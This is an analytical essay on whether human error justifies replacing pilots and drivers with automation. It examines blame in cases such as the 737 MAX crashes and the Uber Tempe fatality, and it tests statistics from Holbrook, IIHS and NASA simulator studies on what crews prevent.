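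Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) add in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the same variability produces both errors and the small adjustments that Chialastri values, so an organisation that eliminated the errors would also lose the adjustments.

Other fields have been slower to accept this. *Human Factors in Security Research* (Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten years of work on computer security and found 48 papers about experts such as programmers and network operators. These papers commonly treated human error as a root cause to remove from the system.

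### Two replies

One reply is that errors are too regular to be just a product of hindsight. Pilots forget to set the flaps for take-off, especially after an interruption. The classes of error that Fitts and Jones devised for aircraft controls also fit other machines. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) compared mistakes in operating cars and computers and found the control errors very similar, although the classes for misread instruments carried over less well. Deliberate rule-breaking has its own patterns. Reason's book *The Human Contribution* compares it to the muddy tracks that people wear across park grass when the official path takes too long.

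This reply works for slips. A pilot who meant to raise the flaps but raised the wheels has made an error by the pilot's own standard, even if a lock had prevented any damage, so we can identify the error without knowing the outcome. The view of Woods, Dekker and Hollnagel is much more convincing for decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to remove ice from the wings a second time, because the same choice can look prudent or reckless depending on what happens next.

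Predictable errors are not automatically a reason to replace people, however. A designer who can predict that pilots will confuse two levers can automate the task or make the levers easier to tell apart. Fitts and Jones's successors successfully did the second by putting a rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever so that pilots could recognise it by touch.

The other reply is that if every act made sense to the person who committed it, perhaps nobody is accountable for anything. Moving the blame up to management does not solve the problem. Managers also act under pressure and with limited information, so an account that excuses a pilot on those grounds must excuse them too.

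Dekker objects to punishment mainly on practical grounds. He argues that threatened staff learn to avoid getting caught, stop reporting problems and hide how they really work, rather than becoming more careful. This is a strong argument against punishing honest mistakes, but a weaker one against penalising people who knowingly ignore a reasonable rule. The doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost made this point about hospitals in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009). They argued that once a hospital has trained its staff and put disinfectant within easy reach, it should penalise doctors who habitually fail to clean their hands.

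Safety managers often separate the two kinds of case with a substitution test, which Reason helped to popularise. They ask whether a colleague with similar training in the same position would probably have done the same thing. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. The test is sensible but hard to apply after a rare emergency, because it may be unclear what most pilots would have done.

### The Boeing 737 MAX at several stopping points

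Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together the accidents killed 346 people. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs with software called MCAS, which was meant to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor reading was false, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly.

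An investigator could trace the Lion Air crash back to the crew's actions and stop there. Pilots could disable MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the horizontal tail, but this crew never used them. The captain countered the software more than 20 times with a thumb switch, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and they lost control. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, used the cut-off switches and landed safely, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. So the accident crew could have saved the aircraft, in the sense that an action available to them would have worked.

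One step back in the chain of causes, the mechanics had installed a second-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop in Florida had calibrated it wrongly. The previous crew had also left important details out of the aircraft's log.

Boeing's designers also contributed to the crashes by letting MCAS act on one sensor although the aircraft had two. They assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off.

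Before that, Boeing had made a commercial decision that pilots of earlier 737s should be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it left MCAS out of their manuals. Hollnagel and Dekker regard the decision to avoid simulator training as directly implicated in the crashes. The FAA had delegated much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing employees. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors without ranking them.

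People still disagree about whether to blame the pilots. The aviation writer William Langewiesche argued in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?* (2019) that better airmanship would have saved both flights. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, had tried the emergency in a simulator and replied that it was wrong to blame the crews. Hollnagel and Dekker write that the pilots "didn't stand much of a chance" against software that nobody had told them about. That fits the Lion Air crew, though the previous night's landing shows that recovery was possible. It fits the Ethiopian crew less well, because Boeing and the FAA had sent airlines warnings and instructions after the first crash.

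The Ethiopian crew used the cut-off switches. But the engines were still at take-off power, and at that speed the force of the air made the manual wheel for the tail too hard to turn. Power to the tail's motor came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, gave MCAS's repeated commands as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that the commands were part of the probable cause, but said the report should have added that the crew could have recovered by managing the emergency properly.

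These two positions are compatible, because the crash would not have happened without the software's false commands, and the crew might still have prevented it by responding differently. Blame depends on whether an ordinary crew would have responded differently with several alarms sounding and the nose dropping, and the NTSB's objection doesn't settle that.

Legal responsibility fell mainly on Boeing, which agreed in 2021 to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Later that year, it accepted liability to the families of those who died in Ethiopia. In 2022, a jury acquitted the former Boeing technical pilot whom prosecutors had charged individually.

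Both crashes are poor evidence for having software do more of the flying, even though anyone who counts designers' mistakes as human error could attribute the crashes entirely to people.

### Blame without effective control

Chialastri asks who is responsible when automation fails too late for people to recover. His example is a Boeing 727's landing in fog at Denver. The autopilot was following the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway when, he says, a random signal in the last 200 feet made the aircraft pitch down sharply. The captain tried to take over but could not prevent a very hard landing. Chialastri cites Dismukes and his co-authors as saying that recovery was, in effect, "impossible".

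He seems to have got the city wrong. The details match American Airlines Flight 1340, which hit the ground short of the runway at Chicago O'Hare on 9 February 1998 and is one of the 19 accidents that Dismukes and colleagues studied. Twenty-three people had minor injuries. The official account, the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Brief*, also differs from his account of the cause. Investigators found no evidence of a stray signal that could have significantly affected the autopilot.

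They found a problem with the autopilot's timing. An autopilot following a landing beam has to become less sensitive as it approaches the runway, or it will overcorrect. This one reduced its sensitivity on a timer set for a 150-second descent from 1,500 feet to a radio marker about half a mile from the runway. Airlines had been landing 727s faster since the early 1980s, and Flight 1340 took about 100 seconds. The autopilot was therefore too sensitive, and it swung the nose up and down by increasing amounts. In 1982 and 1983, the manufacturer had recommended shortening the timer to 105 seconds, but nobody had made the change on this aircraft. In Reason's terms, the latent failure was some 15 years old. The shorter setting might not have fully solved the problem, since it also produced growing swings in simulations, though they were smaller and slower.

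The captain said "I got it" at 140 feet, with the autopilot still engaged. Two seconds later the flight engineer remarked on the aircraft's nose. A second after that, at about 80 feet, the autopilot disconnected, a ground proximity alarm sounded and the captain began to pull up. The aircraft hit the ground two seconds later. This was the captain's first approach of this kind in a 727 outside a simulator.

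The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to keep the nose at a proper angle for landing or for breaking off the approach. It listed the autopilot's swings only as a contributing factor. Yet in its *Safety Recommendation* (2000) to the FAA, the agency asked for modifications to the autopilot, limits on its use and warnings to its operators.

Chialastri is right that the captain had very little time, but "impossible" is too strong. The NTSB thought the crew should have reacted to the first large swings, and the airline's procedures required them to break off an approach that became unsafe. The substitution test can't be answered here because, according to a 2006 presentation by Dismukes and colleagues, there are no data on what percentage of pilots would respond adequately in such a situation.

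*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. The term applies only if the person really had limited control and received more than a fair share of the blame. It does not cover an operator who had a good chance to act and ignored it, even if a computer was involved.

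The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is harder to classify. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across the road when a self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck and killed her. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that the car's manufacturer, Volvo, had installed.

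The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and step in. The NTSB found that she had repeatedly looked down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

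In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Unlike the captain at O'Hare, she had several seconds to react and a working brake pedal, so some of the blame is fair. But Uber had given her the job of catching its software's mistakes alone, for hours at a time. Elish's term fits the fact that only Vasquez received a criminal penalty better than it fits the finding that she was at fault.

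In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how the public divides blame for a crash between human and machine drivers. Participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could overrule the main one, and the researchers varied which driver was a human and which was a machine.

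In some stories, the main driver was steering safely until the backup wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Only the backup had made a mistake, and participants blamed it more than the main driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both had made mistakes. When a human and a machine shared control in these stories, participants blamed the human more, whether the human was the main driver or the backup.

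The Tempe crash fits that condition exactly, because a machine was driving towards a pedestrian and the human backup failed to stop it. The experiment cannot explain the prosecutors' decisions, which depended on evidence and criminal law. But it gives a reason to expect that ordinary jurors would be lenient towards the software, and Awad and colleagues concluded that safety standards for such cars may have to come from legislation rather than jury verdicts.

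## Would removing people remove the accidents attributed to them?

In its 2016 plan for flying taxis, Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators who wanted the safest service would look for "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible". Holbrook and colleagues object that this assumes people make flying less safe. Pilots' high share of accidents does not establish that, because they could contribute to most of the accidents that happen and still prevent far more.

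### What the percentage leaves out

Removing people makes flying safer only if aE > N + P. Here E is the number of human-error accidents, a is the share of them that a machine would avoid, N is the number of accidents the machine would add, and P is the number that people now prevent but the machine would not. The percentage that people quote is E/(E + O), where O is the number of all other accidents, and nobody can work out a, N or P from it.

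If 80 per cent of accidents involve human error, a machine that avoids all of those and changes nothing else will cut the total by 80 per cent, which is the largest possible gain. The percentage does not limit the possible loss, because P consists of accidents that have not happened, and there could be many times more of these than accidents on record.

This model holds O constant, although a machine might avoid some accidents not attributed to human error. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, describes a crash from the NHTSA survey that produced the 94 per cent figure. A woman was driving downhill round a bend in the rain when the car slid on standing water, crossed the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. The rear tyres had no tread, so the researchers assigned the critical reason to the vehicle. They also recorded that she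 was going too fast for the conditions, and a machine driving more slowly might have stayed on the road. Such gains can be subtracted from N.

### Holbrook's thought experiment

In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook, who studies pilots' work at NASA, compared accidents with flights that ended safely. Boeing's worldwide figures for jets from 2007 to 2016 show 388 accidents in 244 million departures. If human error played a part in 80 per cent of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. Holbrook then used an earlier report's figure that pilots intervene to manage aircraft malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights, or about 48.8 million flights over the decade.

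Holbrook wanted to show that anyone who studies only errors and failures ignores nearly all of people's effect on safety. His figures also give a break-even point for replacing pilots. If the machine would avoid all 310 human-error accidents and add none (a = 1 and N = 0), replacing the pilots reduces accidents only if P is below 310. If pilots prevent accidents only through those 48.8 million interventions, this means that fewer than about one intervention in 157,000 prevented an accident that the machine would not have prevented.

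The assumptions favor the machine. Human error includes mistakes by mechanics and air traffic controllers, who would remain after the pilots were removed. If the machine avoided only half of the 310 accidents, the limit would tighten to one intervention in about 315,000, and any new accidents it caused would tighten the limit further.

Holbrook's team at NASA later used the same ratio to make a stronger claim in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, the American airline pilots' union. They write that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed, and conclude that "pilots cause safety every day". The union had an obvious interest in printing this because it was campaigning to keep two pilots in every airliner.

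The ratio compares interventions with accidents, and most interventions do not prevent an accident, although pilots may well deserve the compliment. If one of two cooling units fails and the crew switches to the other, the plane would probably have landed safely without the switch. A machine could also make many of these interventions, because pilots usually deal with malfunctions by following checklists, which is the kind of rule-based work that Chialastri is content to hand over to machines.

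P therefore depends on how many of the interventions prevented an accident and how many of those accidents a machine would also have prevented. Both numbers are unknown. The table below keeps the assumption that the machine avoids all 310 human-error accidents and causes no new ones.

| Interventions that prevented an accident | Accidents prevented by pilots | Share of these that the machine must also prevent to break even |
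|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | None |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 93.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 99.4% |

If only one intervention in a million prevented an accident, the machine could miss all 49 of those interventions and there would still be 261 fewer accidents over the decade. If one in a thousand did, the machine would have to match the crews almost perfectly to reduce accidents. We can't tell from Holbrook's data which rate is closer to the truth.

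Replacing people with machines and counting the accidents would be a slow way to find out. Holbrook and his colleagues cite an estimate that, in a system with one fatal accident per ten million operations, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics. By then, airlines will have changed thousands of other things, and nobody could say with confidence which change had affected the accident rate.

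### Where the 20 per cent comes from

Holbrook's figure for interventions comes from PARC/CAST (2013), a report on cockpit automation by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots. The group used records from trained observers who had watched crews on 9,155 ordinary flights around the world. The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a "threat" on 20 per cent of flights.

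"Threat" is a technical term here, which SKYbrary's *Threat and Error Management (TEM) in Flight Operations* defines as something outside the crew's influence that makes the flight more complex and that the crew must manage to maintain the margins of safety. It need not be close to causing an accident. The malfunctions category covered faults the crew detected in the engines, flight controls and other systems. It also covered items on the minimum equipment list, which sets out what an aircraft may legally fly without, if they affected the operation. A crew that took off knowing a device was out of order, and had planned around it, could therefore count towards the 20 per cent even if nothing broke during the flight.

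So the figure measures how often a threat was present, not how often pilots stepped in to save the aircraft. The wording has grown stronger with each retelling. In his slides of March 2019, Holbrook wrote that pilots "intervene to manage" malfunctions on 20 per cent of flights. The NASA report he co-wrote that November described malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", and by 2024 pilots were described as intervening "to keep flights safe". Much the same thing happened to NHTSA's 94 per cent figure, though here the stronger wording favours people.

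The ratio also depends heavily on which threats one counts. The same observers recorded adverse weather on almost 60 per cent of flights, without distinguishing between minor and severe cases. If Holbrook had used weather instead of malfunctions, he would have found roughly 470,000 interventions for every human-error accident, with no difference in how well the pilots performed.

PARC/CAST provides more direct evidence. It reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, all involving control of the aircraft's path or speed. Investigators had named a malfunction as a factor in 15 per cent of the accidents and more than half of the incidents. The working group describes these incidents as cases where pilots successfully reduced the risk. Something serious had gone wrong in each, so they are better evidence of what pilots prevent than a count of 48.8 million flights. But the incidents cannot show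 how often crews succeed, because the group sorted the cases by outcome and would have counted an event as an accident if the crew had failed.

Some of the problems that pilots prevent would disappear along with them. The working group counts correcting pilots' own errors as one of the ways pilots reduce risk. A captain who notices that the co-pilot has entered the wrong altitude may well prevent an accident, but nobody would have made that mistake in a cockpit without people. Corrections like this should not count towards P.

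Other cases count fully toward P. The group found malfunctions that had no checklist and multiple failures that called for several checklists at once. In these rare situations, the crews relied on their own knowledge and experience. If P is large, cases like these are probably the reason, and a count of routine malfunctions is almost no help in estimating how common the rare ones are.

### How many crashes would a self-driving car avoid?

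Researchers have made more progress in estimating a, the share of human-error accidents that a machine would avoid, for roads. The best-known attempt is *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The researchers read the case files of the crashes in NHTSA's survey and sorted the drivers' contributions into five categories, so one crash could fall into several.

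| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% (crashes with no other type of driver factor) |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast, following too closely, illegal manoeuvres | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
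| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another driver will do | 17% |

The researchers assumed that a self-driving car would see better than a person and would never be drunk or asleep. They therefore credited it with avoiding the crashes that involved only perception errors and those with an incapacitated driver, which together made up 33 per cent. The other 67 per cent could still happen, and the percentages for planning, execution and prediction describe the errors found in them. If driver error plays a part in 94 per cent of crashes, a is about 0.35.

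This estimate was optimistic in some ways. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the researchers imagined a future in which every vehicle drives itself, with sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction. In the model's terms, they set N to zero. They also left out P, because a survey of crashes doesn't include the times a driver avoided a crash by braking for someone else's mistake.

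The one-third figure was pessimistic because the researchers also assumed that self-driving cars would take the same risks as human drivers, speeding and making illegal turns about as often as people do. They wanted to show designers which human errors to avoid copying, but many readers took the figure as a prediction.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition that includes self-driving car companies, replied the day IIHS announced the results. PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) says that engineers can program a car never to speed or break traffic law. The study had found speeding in 23 per cent of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15 per cent. PAVE added these to the 34 per cent that the press was then reporting as avoidable, to get 72 per cent. Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders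 dissent* quotes a longer reply, in which PAVE compared the institute's reasoning to saying that "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". PAVE also claimed that self-driving cars have a huge advantage in performing manoeuvres, which would raise the figure further.

PAVE is right that a car need not copy its passengers' bad habits, and this greatly affects the result, but its arithmetic is less convincing. Mueller notes that one crash may have involved several planning errors, so a driver who sped and ran a red light could be counted in both the 23 and the 15 per cent. PAVE also counted every crash that involved speeding as avoidable, even if the driver had made other mistakes that might have caused it anyway. It described the results as a share of road deaths, although the survey covered crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, most of which kill nobody.

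Obeying the law would not always prevent a crash, either. The woman in the Camry was travelling near the speed limit when she lost control. To avoid her crash, a self-driving car would have had to recognise that the legal speed was too fast for a wet bend on worn tyres. IIHS therefore wants self-driving cars to drive defensively as well as legally, for example by going more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians.

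The institute's figure may be too low for reasons unrelated to speeding. Its researchers counted a crash as preventable by better perception only if the driver had made no other type of error. But a driver who notices a cyclist late and then swerves the wrong way has made errors of both perception and execution, and might not have needed to swerve if they had seen the cyclist earlier. The survey also left out the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and sleepy drivers probably account for a larger share of crashes.

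The two sides disagree most about what companies will choose to build. IIHS expects that passengers' wish to arrive quickly will sometimes conflict with safety, and it cites Uber's fatal crash in Tempe as a case where software failed to predict what a pedestrian would do and then failed to avoid her. PAVE called that crash an outlier and said that no developer had even hinted at letting riders put speed ahead of safety. One crash of a test car is not enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

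Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues write in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment* that self-driving cars will probably eliminate the many crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers. They are unsure whether the cars will prevent crashes for which no driver is directly responsible, and they warn that companies could increase the number of crashes by deploying cars without assessing them properly.

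PAVE conceded that "we can only guess" at the eventual effect of self-driving cars. Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020) reports that the group said working out such avoidance rates was "fundamentally speculative", though it offered a figure of 72 per cent. Both numbers were forecasts based on crashes in which people were driving. Driverless taxis have since driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, and that comparison captures a, N and P together. No such comparison is possible for airliners, because they all still carry pilots.

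## What do pilots prevent that accident records do not show?

Most people in aviation accept that a well-trained crew is essential to safety. Yet Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* that nobody can verify this, because there are almost no data on how many accidents crews prevent. Researchers have looked for evidence on ordinary flights, in accidents that could have been far worse, and in simulators.

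### Learning from what goes right

Safety managers have traditionally tried to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong. They study failures and try to remove the causes. Erik Hollnagel calls this approach Safety-I. He proposes adding Safety-II, in which managers try to ensure that as many things as possible go right and study how people achieve that every day. Like Chialastri, he thinks work succeeds largely because people keep adjusting what they do.

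Holbrook and colleagues applied this idea to airlines in their 2019 study for NASA. They explain it with a story from the Second World War, when the military planned to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit in other places had not come back, so the armour should go where the returning ones had no holes. Wald's colleagues were looking only at survivors, and accident investigators have the opposite problem of looking only at flights that went wrong.

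Ordinary flights often differ from the written plan. Major airports publish arrival routes that specify an aircraft's path, height and speed during descent. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 per cent fully complied with the published path and heights. To comply, an aircraft had to stay within a mile of the centre line and within 300 feet of each altitude restriction.

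The researchers warn that this figure does not show why the other flights deviated, and some crews may have needed to, for example to avoid a storm. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) say in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, written for the FAA, that over 40 per cent of the deviations described in one safety reporting system were intentional. Many began when a controller or crew responded to traffic, a runway change or a flaw in the procedure. But a pilot who leaves the published route by turning early at a controller's request has not necessarily prevented anything. The 12.4 per cent is good evidence that a machine able to fly only the published route would not cope with normal traffic, but it does not show how many accidents pilots prevent.

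Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputes the whole Safety-II programme. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a caricature, because engineers in aviation and defence have spent decades identifying hazards and designing them out before anything goes wrong. She would rather make the system safe by design than rely on operators to adapt. Her objection to Hollnagel's account of the profession's history is strong, but it does not fill the gap in the data that Holbrook and colleagues describe. A more practical difficulty is that a flight can go right in spite of an adjustment, so researchers would need to know what would have happened without the adjustment before crediting it.

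### What crews do on ordinary flights

Holbrook's team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe an unexpected event during routine work. The pilots described preparing a second plan and deciding in advance what would make them switch to it. They listened to other crews on the radio for signs of stress or inexperience, and sometimes put off a decision because acting without more information could make things worse. Pilots who had hit a bird reported it on the shared frequency, which didn't help their own aircraft but warned the one behind.

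The team also questioned 12 air traffic controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. Ten said they adapted in such ways at least once in every session at their position, and nine made decisions at least weekly that no policy or procedure specified. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe what went right. They regarded adapting to routine disturbances as "what they get paid to do", which helps to explain why the records contain so little of it.

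These answers show that experienced people think they adapt constantly. But the researchers had given the controllers a presentation on resilience beforehand, which may have encouraged them to find it in their own work. The interviews also don't show how many of the events would otherwise have ended in an accident.

Flight recordings provide more objective evidence. The team used 1,000 approaches, in half of which the aircraft was too fast at 1,000 feet, to build a machine-learning program that recognised the conditions leading up to the excess speed. They then searched the other 500 for flights on which the program's estimate of the risk rose sharply and fell again. On one, the selected speed was higher than usual for that stage of the descent. When the crew reset it, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed and the estimated risk dropped. On another, the aircraft was descending steeply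 and gaining speed until the pilot reduced the rate of descent.

The recordings show crews acting before they exceeded a limit, on flights that no accident database would include. But flying too fast at 1,000 feet is a warning sign rather than an accident, and a crew can still break off the approach. The recordings also do not show why an aircraft was fast. If the pilots had chosen the speed, they were only correcting their own action. A machine could probably have made the same correction, since the researchers' program detected the danger from the recorded data alone.

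### Fourteen rescues

Sarter and colleagues studied much more dramatic events, accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. They found 14, mainly through an FAA database of lessons from past accidents and the pilots' union's airmanship awards. They included only commercial airliner accidents that ended fairly well despite bad circumstances. Most happened after 1990, but they added a few earlier ones they considered especially relevant. They used Rasmussen's three levels to classify what the crews did, looking for actions that went beyond routine flying and checklists.

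Some of these crews also made mistakes, which the researchers left out because they were studying positive contributions. On American Airlines Flight 1400, for example, the NTSB found that the crew had prolonged an engine fire by interrupting an emergency checklist to do non-essential tasks. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for learning what skilled crews do, but it cannot show how often crews succeed, because a crew that tried something equally clever and crashed would not be on the list.

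United Airlines Flight 232 is the best-known case. In July 1989, the DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when its tail engine broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The aircraft began turning right and was in danger of rolling over. "We had no procedures to follow," the captain, Alfred Haynes, said later.

The crew found they could steer by setting the two remaining engines to different levels of power, since extra thrust on one side turned the aircraft towards the other. The aircraft was also slowly pitching up and down, so they added power on both engines when the nose fell and reduced it when the nose rose to dampen the motion. Denny Fitch, an instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the throttles. Making only right turns, they reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft was doing about 215 knots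 and sinking at 1,620 feet a minute when its right wing dropped just above the runway, and it crashed. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died and 184 survived.

No autopilot of the time could have done this, because the crew had lost the controls that an autopilot moves. It is the report's clearest example of what Chialastri wants pilots for. The emergency was partly foreseen, though. Fitch knew about a Japanese airliner that had crashed in 1985 after losing its hydraulics, had wondered whether a pilot could fly on throttles alone, and had practised it in a simulator. The crew also had clear weather and flat land, and the emergency services were changing shifts, so twice the usual staff were available. Haynes ranked luck first among the reasons anyone survived.

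The crew had to improvise, but engineers later turned their technique into software. In 1995, NASA landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, with a computer steering it by engine power alone.

The aircraft's own software was at fault on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth in October 2008. One of its three air data units began sending false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The autopilot disconnected, the crew heard warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and also that it was flying too fast, and the captain took manual control. Two minutes after the false readings began, the flight control computers pushed the nose down so violently that people were thrown around the cabin. The aircraft lost 650 feet before the pilots stopped the descent, and they regained the height within 20 seconds. About two and a half minutes later, the computers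 pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

The captain worked out that his display was unreliable and used the co-pilot's instead. He kept flying by hand rather than engaging the other autopilot, which Sarter and colleagues think helped him respond faster. He then descended cautiously in wide turns, in case the nose dropped again, and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia. Twelve people had serious injuries and 107 had minor ones, but nobody died. Australian investigators traced the dives to a software defect that let a rare pattern of false readings from one unit trigger a nose-down command.

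The case is strong evidence that automation adds failures of its own. MCAS on the 737 MAX relied on one sensor, but this aircraft had three units to compare, and its designers still missed a dangerous combination. The case is weaker evidence that the pilots prevented an accident, because two dives of a few hundred feet do not show that the aircraft would have crashed without them. The crew's more valuable contribution may have been deciding which instruments to believe when the warnings conflicted.

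### Similar failures with different outcomes

Sarter and colleagues selected successful rescues to study, but they partly made up for this by comparing three of those rescues with two disasters. They classed all five cases as failures of both engines.

| Flight | What happened | Height when the engines stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 (1988) | Rain and hail entered the engines; the crew landed on a grass levee | 16,500 feet | 1 minor injury among 45 people |
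| SAS 751 (1991) | Ice from the wings damaged the engines; the crew landed in a field | About 3,000 feet | 92 injured among 129 |
| Air Transat 236 (2001) | A fuel leak emptied the tanks; the crew glided to the Azores | 39,000 and 33,000 feet | 18 injured among 306 |
| Tuninter 1153 (2005) | The wrong fuel gauges hid empty tanks; the crew ditched in the sea | 23,000 and 22,000 feet | 16 dead among 39 |
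| TransAsia 235 (2015) | One engine failed and the crew shut down the other | About 1,500 feet | 43 dead among 58 |

The researchers conclude that the more successful crews communicated well with one another and with controllers, and that the other crews showed confusion or panic. This is plausible, but the researchers knew how each flight had ended, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that knowing the outcome makes some facts look more important than they did at the time.

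The Air Transat aircraft was also about 11,000 feet higher than the Tuninter one when its last engine stopped, so it could glide further. It is fair to call its crew rescuers, but they had added to the danger by transferring fuel towards the leak to balance the tanks.

TransAsia 235 is the strongest case against trusting pilots. The aircraft still had a working engine until the crew misdiagnosed the problem and switched it off. A machine that simply left that engine running would have done better. Improvisation and misdiagnosis both come from people acting on their own understanding of a confusing situation, so any estimate of the accidents crews prevent has to be weighed against the accidents they cause in this way.

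### An airspeed failure in the simulator

An experiment avoids selected cases by giving every crew the same failure. Airliners measure speed with pitot tubes, forward-facing pipes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. If ice blocks a tube, the airspeed reading can look normal in level flight, but it rises and falls with the aircraft's altitude instead of its speed. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed.

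Etherington and colleagues recruited 36 pilots from five airlines to fly a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. Two pilots worked together in some runs, and one flew alone in others. In a third set, one pilot flew while the other rested and rejoined two minutes after an instrument failure. The researchers blocked one pitot tube at 35,000 feet, and a controller then told the crew to climb to 37,000. During the climb, the airspeed shown on one side began to rise falsely. An amber message appeared when the two sides differed by five knots, and an extremely loud overspeed alarm followed eight to ten seconds later.

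Two thirds of the two-pilot crews noticed the problem before the alarm, compared with 56 per cent of those with a resting pilot and a third of the pilots flying alone. Nearly all crews immediately disconnected the autopilot, as they had learned to do in training. Flying by hand was then difficult, because the range between too slow and too fast is narrow at that height. Eight of the 18 crews set off the stall warning at least once, and five actually flew too fast. Three did both, so ten crews had at least one of these problems. About 90 per cent of the stall warnings came while a pilot was in effect flying alone.

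Lone pilots also took longer to start the right checklist, although the paper puts the difference at 50 per cent in one place and at double the time in another. Two-pilot crews did not do better on every measure. Half of them diverted to Denver, where the weather was bad, while captains flying alone always diverted and mostly chose an airport with good weather.

The researchers set out to quantify the pilot's contribution to safety, but every condition had at least one pilot. They therefore measured what a second pilot adds, in roughly half a dozen runs per condition. To measure what having any pilot prevents, they would have needed runs with only the automation to handle the failure.

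Those runs might have gone well. The researchers call the failure relatively benign, and most of the false indications cleared when the aircraft returned to its original height. Crews typically re-engaged the autopilot on the unaffected side within a minute. A machine that correctly identified the blocked tube could have used that autopilot from the start and avoided the risky period of hand-flying. If it had relied on the blocked tube instead, it might have slowed the aircraft into a real stall.

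The same pilots coped better with a failure that the aircraft identified for them. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes a leak that set off specific warning lights and had its own checklist. In all 18 runs, the crews continued to Albuquerque and landed safely.

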